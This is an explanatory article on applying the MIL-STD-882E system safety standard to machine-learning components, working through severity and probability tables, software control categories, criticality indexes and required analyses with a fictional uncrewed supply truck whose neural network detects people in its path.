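# Applying MIL-STD-882 system safety practice to machine-learning components

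## The standard, its risk levels and learned components

MIL-STD-882 is the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. System safety engineers look for ways a system could kill, injure or cause damage, estimate how severe and how likely each is, and change the design before anyone gets hurt. The standard covers all kinds of equipment and infrastructure, including their software, from first design to disposal. Its present edition dates from 2012, when people had written nearly all military software by hand. Defense programs now have to apply it to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behavior comes from training on data.

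MIL-STD-882 defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage or environmental harm, and a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. The aim is a level of risk that a responsible official is willing to accept, which is usually above zero. The subtitle of the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) describes the goal as the safest possible systems "consistent with mission requirements and cost effectiveness".

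### From the first edition to Change 1

The catalogue record of the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) dates the first edition to 15 July 1969 and shows revisions in 1977, 1984, 1993, 2000 and 2012. Over those years the Department of Defense changed how much it prescribed. Edition C, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), consisted largely of numbered tasks that a contract could impose, and its appendix already included an example matrix for software hazards. Edition D, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2000), dropped the task descriptions after the acquisition reform of the 1990s, which aimed to remove detailed military specifications from contracts. A contract that cited edition D without further detail bound the contractor only to the general requirements in section 4.

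A revision was under way by 2009. *Overview of Draft MIL-STD-882D w/CHANGE 1* (Smith and Forbes, 2009) described the draft as evolutionary and listed better standardization and closer integration with systems engineering among the draft's aims. The revision became edition E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), dated 11 May 2012. This edition restored the task descriptions at the request of government and industry, raised the dollar values in the severity categories, added a probability level for hazards that no longer exist, and introduced techniques for software. The tasks are still optional. If a contract names the standard but no task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

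The Department issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023, and the catalogue record lists it as the active version. Change 1 had a narrow purpose, which Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces to the action plan on civilian harm that the Secretary of Defense approved in August 2022. The plan required the Department to update the standard by the end of fiscal year 2023 so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features such as a planned abort after launch. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm as death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects that are not military objectives, as a result of military operations during hostilities. The definition extends, as far as practicable, to the services and infrastructure on which civilian life depends. Change 1 also added civilian-harm requirements to the examples of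 requirements that a program must identify and pass on to its suppliers.

The edits Hales lists do not change the risk tables or the software provisions, so the 2012 text remains the reference for both, at least while a joint working group considers whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civil one.

### An uncrewed supply truck

Suppose a program is developing an uncrewed truck to carry supplies between depots and forward units. The truck and all its figures are fictional. Each truck has a life of 5,000 operating hours. A learned component, a neural network, checks forward-camera images for people in the path and requests braking when it detects one. On average, a person enters the path once every 100 hours, or 50 times in a truck's life.

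The hazard is that a truck does not brake in time for a person in its path. The network may have missed the person, the braking request may have arrived too late, or the brakes may have failed. The standard's term for such mechanisms is "causal factors". The worst mishap is that the truck strikes the person.

### The eight steps

Edition E sets out a process of eight elements. Programs usually follow them in the order below, but may have to repeat earlier steps.

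1. The program manager, who is the responsible government official, and the contractor document their approach: how safety fits into the engineering work, which requirements apply, and how officials will accept risk. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a running record of every hazard from discovery to acceptance.
2. Engineers identify hazards by a systematic analysis of hardware, software, interfaces, human users, intended use and operating environment. They draw on mishap data and on lessons from similar systems.
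3. They assess the risk of each hazard by giving its possible mishap a severity category and a probability level.
4. They identify possible mitigation measures and estimate how much each would reduce the risk.
5. The program selects and implements measures, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and reports progress at technical reviews.
6. Engineers verify that each measure is in place and validate that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
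7. The appropriate authority accepts the remaining risk before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it.
8. After fielding, the program office keeps the record current and watches for changes in hardware, software, users, missions and mishap data. A new hazard, or a higher risk than before, needs a fresh acceptance.

Little in this list depends on how the software was developed. For the truck, engineers can write down the hazard, name the missed detection as a causal factor and track the hazard to acceptance, much as they would for a radar with hand-written logic. Step 2 takes more work than it seems to, because the "operating environment" now has to include everything that might appear in front of the camera. Steps 3 and 6 are harder, because someone has to state how likely the failure is and show that the mitigation works.

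### Severity, probability and the matrix

Table I of the standard defines four severity categories. Meeting any one criterion in a row is enough.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Environmental impact | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
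| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A blow from a loaded truck can kill, so the truck's worst mishap is Catastrophic. Many low-speed collisions would do less harm, but the table's criterion is what a mishap *could* result in. Edition C was more explicit because it defined hazard severity by the "worst credible mishap", a phrase absent from edition E's definition. The category does not depend on who dies, and under the 2012 text a villager who walks in front of the truck counted as much as a soldier.

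For probability, the standard has six levels in words. Appendix A adds example numbers, and the appendix is guidance only.

| Probability level | In the life of one item | Across a fleet | Example number (Appendix A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 0.1 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
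| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but one can reasonably expect it | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one may assume it will not occur | Unlikely, but possible | Under 0.000001 |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

The risk matrix then turns each pair of ratings into a risk level.

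| Severity | A (Frequent) | B (Probable) | C (Occasional) | D (Remote) | E (Improbable) | F (Eliminated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Catastrophic) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2 (Critical) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 (Marginal) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4 (Negligible) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

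The Catastrophic row has no Low level, so however good the detector becomes, the truck's risk stays at Medium or above unless the program removes the hazard. The Remote probability level spans a factor of a thousand, while Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten, so even a large improvement within Remote leaves the risk level unchanged.

The probability level depends on the denominator used. Appendix A allows several, including the life of one item, flight hours and miles driven. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 ended with the truck striking the person. Over the 50 encounters in a truck's life, that gives 0.05 expected strikes, which is Probable, and the risk is High. Dividing by the truck's 5,000 operating hours gives 0.00001 strikes per hour. In the same table, that rate is Remote, and the risk drops to Serious even though the truck has not changed.

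The verbal definitions and the numbers also fit together poorly. At 0.05 strikes per life, about one truck in twenty would ever strike anyone, and few people would say that such an event "will occur several times" in the life of an item. A reviewer using only the verbal definitions might well choose Remote. The standard generally prefers representative quantitative data to qualitative judgment where such data exist. It also requires a program to document its numerical definitions, and a careful reviewer will ask for them before looking at any rating. This example assumes that the truck's program chose the life of one truck as its denominator and Appendix A's numbers as its levels.

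### The order of preference for reducing risk

The standard ranks five kinds of mitigation for risks that are too high, from most to least effective. A program should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough, so engineers may not simply choose the cheapest one.

The preferred measure is to eliminate the hazard through design, for instance by moving the supplies on a route that people physically cannot enter. The second choice is a design change that reduces severity or probability, such as a lower top speed, which reduces both. The third is engineered features and devices, which generally either actively interrupt the sequence of events leading to a mishap or reduce its risk. The fourth is warning devices, such as a horn and flashing lights on the truck. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and a program should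 avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical mishaps. A hazard cannot be rated Eliminated on the basis of training or warnings, however extensive.

The truck's neural network ranks third in the standard's order of precedence because it is an engineered feature, meant to interrupt a mishap that the moving truck would otherwise cause. The standard's definition of a safety-critical item includes items that mitigate a hazard with Catastrophic or Critical potential, so a developer cannot avoid scrutiny of the network by calling it a driving aid and treating only the brakes as safety equipment. The ranking also gives a reviewer reason to ask, before discussing neural networks, why the program did not lower the speed or fence the route. A lower speed makes every collision milder, including those in which the network misses the person, while detection with late braking may leave a collision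 as deadly as before.

### Why failure probability alone does not suffice for software

The probability level for a brake valve can come from recorded failures per hour of use, since valves wear and manufacturers sell thousands of near-identical ones. Software does not wear out. Given the same input and internal state, an ordinary program always produces the same output, right or wrong. How often it fails depends on how often it encounters conditions that expose a mistake in it, and a program written for one vehicle has no record on other vehicles from which to estimate this.

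MIL-STD-882E states that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Software is generally application-specific, and engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware. They must therefore rate how severe the mishap would be and how much control the software has over the hardware. Together, these ratings give a criticality index, which determines the analysis and testing the program must do. Probability still has a role, since the standard says only that the assessment cannot rely *solely* on severity and probability, and the results of the software work feed back into the risk assessment of the whole system.

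Two companion documents give more detail on software. The Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook (2010) is the Department's general guidance on finding and controlling software's contribution to hazards, and edition E refers readers to it for instructions on conducting the required analyses. According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), Department of Defense Instruction 5000.88 directs a program's lead systems engineer to apply the standard's method and to use the handbook as a guide to acceptable software risk. The Implementation Guide (Revision B, 2018), from the military services' software safety authorities, breaks the software part of edition E into process steps and tasks. Programs use it to decide what a given level of rigor (the required set of analysis and test tasks) involves in practice.

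A trained network falls under these provisions because Edition E defines software as a combination of computer instructions and computer data. The network's instructions are a fairly short program that performs arithmetic, and its data are a very large table of numbers that the program uses.

### How a learned component gets its behavior, and its errors

The numbers in that table are the network's weights. The truck's network takes the brightness values of an image, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers according to the weights, and produces a score between 0 and 1 for "person in the path". Before training, the weights are arbitrary, and so is the score. Developers then run the network on a large collection of images, each labeled with the right answer. After each batch of images, an algorithm calculates which direction to adjust each weight to bring the scores closer to the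 labels, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. The algorithm repeats this step many thousands of times.

In symbols, let f_w(x) be the score that a network with weights w gives to image x, and let y be the label, 1 for a person and 0 for none. Training is a search for weights w that make the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small over the n training images, where the loss ℓ grows as the score moves away from the label. The developers choose the images, the labels, the loss and the layout of the layers. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nowhere in the finished network is there a line that a reviewer could read as the rule for recognizing a person.

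A low average loss on the training images proves little by itself, since a network with enough weights can fit the peculiarities of those images. Developers therefore hold back a test set of labeled images that play no part in training, and count the network's mistakes on it, called classification errors. For the truck, there are two kinds. A missed detection may leave a person in front of a moving truck, while a false alarm makes the truck brake unnecessarily. The developers set the score above which the network requests braking, and lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. A single accuracy figure does not show this tradeoff. Suppose the test set holds 4,000 images with a person and 6,000 without, and the network misses 12 people and gives 60 false alarms. It is wrong on 0.72 percent of all images, but the relevant figure for the hazard is the miss rate, which is 12 in 4,000,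 or 0.3 percent.

The failure rate reported for a learned component depends on the test set as well as the network. Developers can measure this rate by counting failures over thousands of images, which seems to avoid the difficulty that led edition E's drafters away from probability, but the rate may not hold in the field. Suppose a test set has 4,000 images of people, 3,800 taken in daylight and 200 at dusk, and the network misses 4 people in daylight (about 0.1 percent) and 8 at dusk (4 percent). The reported miss rate is 0.3 percent. If units in the field then run half their trips at dusk, the expected miss rate is the average of the daylight and dusk rates, about 2 percent, or roughly seven times the reported rate. The network's weights are unchanged, but the rate rises because the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the truck meets in use and their frequencies, differs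 from the mix in the test set.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Engineers can correct for it in the dusk example because the test set contains some dusk images, so they can reweight the results once they know how the units drive. They cannot do this if the truck meets something absent from both the training and test images, such as people in white camouflage on snow, because the test provides no miss rate for it. Even the milder dusk shift could increase the number of people missed. If, for simplicity, one image decided each encounter, a miss rate of 0.3 percent would mean 0.15 missed people on average over the 50 encounters in a truck's life, and a rate of 2 percent would mean one.

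## Assigning a control category and criticality index to a learned function

Engineers rate software one function at a time, in a table called a functional hazard analysis. The Implementation Guide (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E*, 2018) lists four failures for analysts to consider for each function: it does not happen when it should, it malfunctions, it happens out of sequence, or it happens at the wrong time. Analysts record the consequence of each failure and give the function the severity of the worst one. The truck's person detection is therefore rated Catastrophic because of missing or late braking requests, even if most false alarms do no harm.

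The guide uses the *unmitigated* severity, so a program cannot claim a milder severity on the grounds that some other device would probably stop the truck in time. Such a device can affect only the second rating, the software control category.

### The five control categories

The control category in *MIL-STD-882E* describes a function's autonomy, command and control authority, and redundant fault tolerance in the context of the surrounding system. Smith (2012), in a briefing on the then-new edition also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, says the definitions come from the 2010 joint software safety handbook. Categories 2 and 3 each have two definitions, one for software that controls hardware and one for software that informs people.

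| Category | Software that controls hardware | Software that informs people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Autonomous) | Has control authority, with no possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity to prevent the mishap or hazard | None |
| 2 (Semi-autonomous) | Has control authority, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and intervene | Displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action; a software failure or delay allows the mishap |
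| 3 (Redundant fault tolerant) | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, in a system with redundant, independent fault-tolerant mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition | Generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, detection and display |
| 4 (Influential) | None | Generates safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap |
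| 5 (No safety impact) | Has no authority over safety-significant hardware | Provides and carries no safety-significant information |

The standard does not define "control entity". Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, interpret it as the outside hardware, other software or person that intervenes. They found almost no published guidance on choosing a category and proposed their own rules. A function starts in category 1 and moves to a less autonomous category only when its control structure matches that category's description. Subfunctions inherit the category of the function they serve, and a subfunction that serves several functions takes the most autonomous of their categories. If the truck's network also fed a map display for the convoy commander, it would keep its braking rating.

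A strict reader could use two notes in the definitions to keep every neural network in category 1. A note to category 1 mentions "interacting parallel processors", and a note to category 2 assumes moderately complex software with "no parallel processing, or few interfaces". Neural networks usually run on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, though the drafters were probably thinking of several processors exchanging control signals. The standard allows a program to tailor the definitions with formal approval, and it would be sensible to settle this point early.

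### From category to criticality index

The second matrix in the standard combines the control category with severity.

| Control category | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
| 2 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
| 3 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 | Index 4 |
| 4 | Index 3 | Index 4 | Index 4 | Index 4 |
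| 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 |

The standard states explicitly that the software safety criticality matrix does not assess risk, although it resembles the risk matrix. Index 1 differs from index 2 in requiring code analysis. A Catastrophic function has index 1 in both control categories 1 and 2, so it needs code analysis unless it qualifies for category 3. This gives developers of learned components a strong reason to want category 3.

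### Three designs of the truck

In the first design, the network alone controls braking. No other sensor covers the path, and nobody monitors it. If the network misses a person, nothing else can intervene, so the function is in control category 1 and has a criticality index of 1.

In the second design, a supervisor in another vehicle watches the truck's video and can press a stop button. This is category 2 only if the supervisor has time to intervene when the network fails to brake. Suppose the truck travels at 8 meters per second (about 29 km/h) and needs 8 meters to stop once the brakes engage. The network normally requests braking 40 meters from a person, and the supervisor needs 3 seconds to notice that the truck has not slowed and send it a stop signal. The truck covers 24 meters in those 3 seconds and 8 more while braking, so it stops 8 meters short of the person. If someone steps out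 from behind a parked vehicle 25 meters ahead, the supervisor is too late, although the network could still have stopped the truck. In that situation the function is autonomous even if the documents list it as category 2, though the index is 1 in either case.

The third design needs more thought, because category 3 calls for a control entity to complete the software's command. That arrangement suits a missile launcher, where the dangerous failure is an unwanted command. Tran and colleagues observe that when two controllers must agree, the failure of either one prevents further action. This is safe for a launcher, but if a second controller had to confirm each braking request, its failure could stop the truck from braking and cause it to hit someone. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, ran into the same difficulty and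 left open whether software that fails to issue a command counts as a failure under category 3.

The truck's designers can avoid this problem by reversing the command. The network then sends a "path clear, keep driving" command several times a second. A separate controller passes it to the motor only while a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a radar also report a clear path. If any of the three reports otherwise or stops sending a signal, the truck stops, using a second brake circuit if the first fails. If these mechanisms cover every hazardous condition on the program's list, the function is in category 3 and has index 2. This design causes more unnecessary stops, since any one of the three can halt the truck.

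### Whether one lidar emergency stop is enough

A program with a tight budget may prefer to keep the first design and add a single lidar that triggers the brakes whenever something solid comes too close. The lidar's logic is a few hand-written lines of code, and it would detect many of the people the network misses. Adding it does not justify assigning the network to category 3, however, because the design does not meet the wording of that category's definition.

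The network brakes, or fails to brake, independently, and the lidar acts alongside it rather than completing its command. The definition also requires redundant "mechanisms", in the plural. Smith interprets this as at least two for software that issues commands and at least three for software that generates information, where the definition uses "several". His readings have no official standing, but a single mechanism is hard to reconcile with the plural.

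The mechanisms must also deal with *each* defined hazardous condition, which a lidar may not do. It may detect a person standing on a road but miss one lying in tall grass, and it does not protect against a failed brake. Tran and colleagues list six conditions for calling controllers independent: they receive data from different sources, decide independently, act independently, are built independently, operate independently and fail independently. The lidar meets the first two. It does not act independently if it uses the same brake actuator as the network, and it does not fail independently if one splash of mud can cover both the lidar and the camera.

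The lidar stop fits category 2 better, because it is a safety mechanism with time to intervene. Even that is debatable, because the category 2 definition also uses the plural "mechanisms", and Smith assumes two there as well. His fault trees, diagrams that combine the failures needed for a mishap, give the same result for categories 2 and 3. He assumes that the software always fails and that each of the two hardware mechanisms has a nominal failure probability of 1 in 10,000, so both models produce 1 in 100 million. The categories differ in how the system is arranged, which a reviewer has to judge from the design.

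| Truck design | Control category | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 | 1 |
| Network with one lidar emergency stop | 2 at best | 1 |
| Network with a supervisor who has time to intervene | 2 | 1 |
| Network whose "keep driving" command needs independent confirmation, with every hazardous condition covered | 3 | 2 |

The lidar may still be the best safety investment in the program. It lowers the chance that the truck hits someone, which belongs in the hazard's risk assessment, but it does not reduce the analysis the network needs.

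### The Navy's sandbox study

The ratings above were assigned without considering how the network learned its behavior, and a study funded by the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the safety of Navy weapons, found that considering it is unnecessary. The study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), practices on an invented system that combines techniques under research at naval commands. Two pickup trucks carry two robots part of the way to a recipient, and the robots walk the rest. The robots follow satellite-navigation waypoints until they are close, then a neural network trained on synthetic images recognizes the recipient's side profile and steers them toward that person. Other learned functions plan the mission and choose the routes.

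The packages are hazardous, so handing one to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. Both robots must arrive together because the recipient will not wait, and the second package might go to a stranger. The homing network is called a "seeker", a term from missile guidance, so the exercise probably stands in for a missile system.

The study found no gap in functional hazard analysis as a way of rating learned functions. A function gets the same severity, control category and criticality index whether or not it uses machine learning. This judgment is based on analysis of the design, since the sandbox was still being built and the study did not compare ratings by independent teams. It is persuasive for severity and for control category 1, which depend on what the function does in the system.

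The wording of the rating step can stay as it is, but a category 2 or 3 rating needs different evidence for a learned component. The note to category 3 assumes adequate fault detection and annunciation, meaning that the system detects when the software has failed and reports it. When a network misses a person, it produces a low score, just as it does for an empty road, and the computer running it works normally, so no fault is reported. A backup that waits for a fault signal will therefore never act on such a miss, and only one that checks the road independently can help.

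Nagy and colleagues then add three columns to the analysis table, one for each of three recommendations.

The first step is to score every safety-significant function that may contain machine learning for its "AI Type". A function gets one point if its developers build the algorithm from approximations of reality, such as simulations or synthetic data, and one point if they build it from a sample of a larger population. Any score above zero makes the function an AI Type, and a score of two is treated the same as a score of one. The truck's network scores at least one, because no collection of photographs contains every person it will meet, and two if some of the images are synthetic. The label also applies to some functions that don't use machine learning. A hand-coded table of braking distances fitted to a few dozen test runs would score a point, which is reasonable because it can also be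 wrong between the measured points. For an AI Type, the analyst records the algorithm and, if it is a deep network, asks whether there is enough training data and whether the developers considered simpler methods.

The second recommendation is to verify that the function needs machine learning. The analyst asks whether developers could write conventional code instead, perhaps by dividing the problem into smaller populations. For example, the truck would not need a network on a cleared, fenced road if it stopped for any object taller than a curb. The same rule would stop it every few meters on a track with overhanging brush.

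The third is to justify the function's autonomy. The program documents how the design can include a person, or conventional hardware or software, as a check. If the design cannot include one, the program records the function's limitations, including its expected success rate, the origin of its training data and whether outsiders will review them.

### When a lower rating reflects a real check

The study mainly recommends reducing the software's control. Its authors doubt that anyone can carry out the full set of index 1 tasks on a learned function, and they recommend category 3 as the goal for all software with a Catastrophic hazard. They concede this is harder for machine learning, since the learned function is often the only part of a system that processes the data.

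A second channel with simple logic can protect people from mistakes in the network that no one knows how to find, and engineers can analyze that channel by ordinary means. But safety then depends on that channel. Smith quotes a convention from the joint handbook under which analysts assume that software always fails unless analysis or other assurance shows otherwise. For the truck, analysts would therefore rate the confirming controller as if the network were absent, which would probably give the controller index 1. A program that assigns index 2 to both the network and the controller, each because of the other, has not done the full set of tasks on either one.

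Programs also have a financial incentive to choose a milder category, since Smith points out that it may save them the expense of code analysis. A reviewer should expect designs in which the second channel exists mainly on paper, particularly designs that name a person as that channel, because this is the cheapest kind to add on paper.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, propose adding people to lower a function's criticality. They argue that if a function includes human involvement, its criticality is not so high and it needs no code check. The matrix does not support this for a Catastrophic hazard, because a person with time to intervene moves the function to control category 2, which still has a criticality index of 1.

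Their method examines, for each task, whether a person can observe the machine, predict its next action and direct it. They apply it to the sandbox robots, whose operator has a screen with controls to take over, cancel or abort a delivery, and to verify the recipient visually. They conclude that a person who checks the recipient's identity "as seen by the robot" reduces the network's autonomy. That person sees the same image as the network, so glare or a bad camera angle could mislead both, and the check does not meet Tran and colleagues' first condition for independence.

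Nagy and Miller call final approval "meaningless" if the user lacks confidence in how the algorithm performs under real conditions, and they list overreliance by operators among the causes of failure. Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it automation bias. The method cannot measure this bias because analysts grade the abilities of person and machine subjectively.

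With the truck's miss rate of 0.3 percent and one encounter every 100 hours, a supervisor would wait about 33,000 hours on average for the first miss, or more than 16 years of full-time work. Until then, the truck would brake every time it needed to, with some false alarms. Few people would still be ready to respond within 3 seconds when the miss came. Improving the network would make the supervisor even less likely to be ready, because misses would be rarer.

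A program can test its supervisors late in a long, uneventful shift by putting a dummy in the road and switching off the network's braking request. The share of these staged misses that supervisors catch is evidence of whether they actually check the network, whereas a stop button shows only that they could.

Decision-support tools can more easily get a less critical rating because they don't control hardware. Suppose a program buys a learned route planner that recommends roads with few pedestrians, and a dispatcher approves each route. The developer might propose category 4, which gives a Catastrophic hazard an index of 3, two levels less critical than the index for the truck's own network. But if the dispatcher approves every route the planner recommends, the planner is in effect choosing the roads.

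A reviewer could refuse category 4 on two grounds, both based on its definition. The category covers only tools that require no operator action to avoid a mishap, and here the dispatcher would have to reject a bad route. It also covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible severity. Smith reads the category the same way. That leaves the Catastrophic and Critical entries in the category 4 row of the matrix with little to apply to, and a developer could exploit this inconsistency by citing the matrix without the definitions. On the stricter reading, the planner needs several independent checks to reach category 3, such as recent pedestrian counts that the dispatcher gets from another source.

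## Required software analysis and what it shows about a trained network

For each criticality index, the standard names only broad kinds of analysis and testing. Appendix A of the Implementation Guide from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities breaks them into tasks, each with a responsible party and a product to deliver.

| Criticality index | Analysis in the standard | Testing in the standard | Examples of tasks that start at this index in Appendix A |
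|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None | None |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Trace each safety requirement to a hazard; run unit tests |
| 3 | Requirements, architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Trace code to design requirements; execute every statement in tests |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | In-depth, safety-specific | Separate critical functions from less critical ones; test invalid and out-of-range inputs |
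| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | In-depth, safety-specific | Inspect the code line by line; confirm that every variable has a predefined behavior |

The tasks accumulate, so a function with index 1 needs all of them. The buyer and the developer may tailor the table, but the guide recommends changing only which indexes a task applies to. It advises against rewording a task except in special circumstances. A trained network could reasonably count as such a circumstance, since much of the wording concerns statements, variables and branches. Several groups have proposed substitute tasks on the training data.

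### The default risk level for missing tasks

If the tasks for index 1 are unspecified or incomplete, the program must record the software's contribution to system risk as High. For indexes 2, 3 and 4, the corresponding levels are Serious, Medium and Low. The program manager must then document a decision either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance. If the truck's network alone controls braking and nobody can analyze its code, the contribution is High, no matter how few people the network fails to detect in tests.

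Completing the required analysis tasks does not guarantee a lower risk level, because the results feed into the hazard's risk assessment. An optional table in the standard's Appendix B rates a software defect by how many safeguards remain. A defect that can lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap is rated High if no safeguard remains, Serious if one independent interlock or human action remains, Medium if two do, and Low if three do.

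Much therefore depends on what "incomplete" means. Nagy and Sivapragasam doubt that anyone can finish the index 1 tasks for a learned function. They list as an open question what architecture, design or code analysis would mean for a network that its developers only partly understand. A developer could reply that the program running the network is ordinary code, that reviewers have read every line, and that all the tasks are complete.

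*MIL-STD-882E* defines level of rigor as the depth and breadth of analysis needed for sufficient confidence that a *function* will perform as required, which counts against this reply. The truck's function is to detect people, and reading the program that multiplies the weights gives no confidence that it will. On this interpretation, the code analysis is incomplete even if every form is signed, and the default applies.

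### Requirements, architecture and design analysis

Requirements analysis checks that engineers have written down what the software must do to control each hazard, and that there is a way to verify each requirement. For hand-written code, engineers can make each requirement specific enough for a programmer to implement directly. For example, "stop for obstacles" becomes "brake if the lidar reports an object closer than 12 meters".

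The upper levels work just as well for the truck's network. Engineers can require a braking request 40 meters before a person, a response within 0.2 seconds and a maximum miss rate. The next level down would have to state which patterns of brightness values make up a person, and nobody knows how to write that. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe two ordinary ways to specify a program, by its output for each input or by the method it must use. For a learned component, developers choose a data set and a training objective, which implicitly determine the specification. Verification means comparing behavior with a specification, so Kroll and Berzins ask what a learned component can be verified against. The labeled images are the closest thing to a specification, but they give the correct output only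 for the images in that set.

Engineers can still limit what the network is allowed to do, whatever it has learned. If its only output is a braking request, a reviewer can verify that no score will make the truck accelerate. Kroll and Berzins think such bounds support strong claims, though the claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. This bound rules out a dangerous command, but it doesn't prevent the main hazard, which is that the network fails to request braking when it is needed. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) also suggest splitting a model into smaller ones with narrower tasks, which gives engineers more places to write a requirement.

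Of the required analyses, architecture analysis loses the least when applied to a trained network, because it can treat the network as a box with inputs and outputs. If the camera freezes on an image of an empty road, the network will keep scoring that image as empty and the truck will keep driving. A reviewer can find this failure on a block diagram, without knowing the network's weights, and ask for a check on each image's time stamp.

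Design analysis gives mixed results. Reviewers can examine the input image size, the layer layout and the braking threshold, and may find a serious error with simple arithmetic. Suppose the camera covers 60 degrees and the software shrinks each image to 320 pixels across before the network receives it. A person half a meter wide at 40 meters fills about 0.7 degrees, or fewer than 4 pixels across. That is a poor basis for a detection, and better training will not restore the detail lost in shrinking.

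Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to the part of the design that fulfills it. The network has no separate module for "detect a person who is lying down," because training adjusts the weights together for all the images. Appendix A calls for a trace from code to design requirements at indexes 1, 2 and 3. A program that qualifies for index 2 through independent safeguards therefore avoids the code inspections but still needs a trace, which it cannot provide for the weights.

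### Code analysis and opacity

For code analysis, the Implementation Guide lists questions for reviewers. Does the code do what its designers intended? Have they accounted for abnormal inputs? Does it contain unused code or unintended functions? Can two processes corrupt shared data?

All of these have answers for the program that loads an image, applies the weights and sends the braking request. They are worth finding because mistakes in this program can disable a good network. For example, if the developers trained the network on images with colors in the order red, green, blue, but the truck's camera delivers blue, green, red, the network would process images in the wrong colors without any error message. A reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the training program with the truck's program. Comparing checksums, which are numbers calculated from the contents of a file, can reveal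 that the weights on the truck differ from those the developers tested.

The questions about intention cannot be answered for individual weights. One of the index 1 tasks is to verify that every variable in a safety-critical module has a predefined behavior that serves the function's objective. For a network with a million weights, a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work. That work would be wasted, because a weight of 0.137 has no meaning apart from the others.

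Engineers call such a network opaque because reviewers can have every weight and every step of the arithmetic and still be unable to say what rule it follows. Mohseni and colleagues attribute this to the large number of variables. They also cite an analysis of automotive safety practice by Salay and colleagues, which found that about 40 percent of software safety methods did not apply to machine learning. Most methods do apply to the truck, which is consistent with that finding. But the percentage gives every method equal weight, and the ones that fail for the truck are those meant to show that the software recognizes people.

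### Structural coverage

Testing every input is impractical. An 8-by-8 image of black or white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, which would take about 585,000 years to check at a million per second. Testers of hand-written code therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that their tests exercise. Appendix A calls for coverage of every statement from index 3, adds condition/decision coverage at index 2, and requires modified condition/decision coverage only at index 1.

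A condition is a single true-or-false test, and a decision is the whole expression that selects a branch. Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests in which every condition and every decision takes both values. Testers must also show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same. If the lidar stop uses the rule "brake if (obstacle AND moving) OR button", four tests are enough, although the three conditions have eight combinations.

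| Test | Obstacle | Moving | Button | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. If the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the truck would brake in test 2 with no obstacle, and the tester would find the mistake. The method works here because the programmer's choices are in the code's branches.

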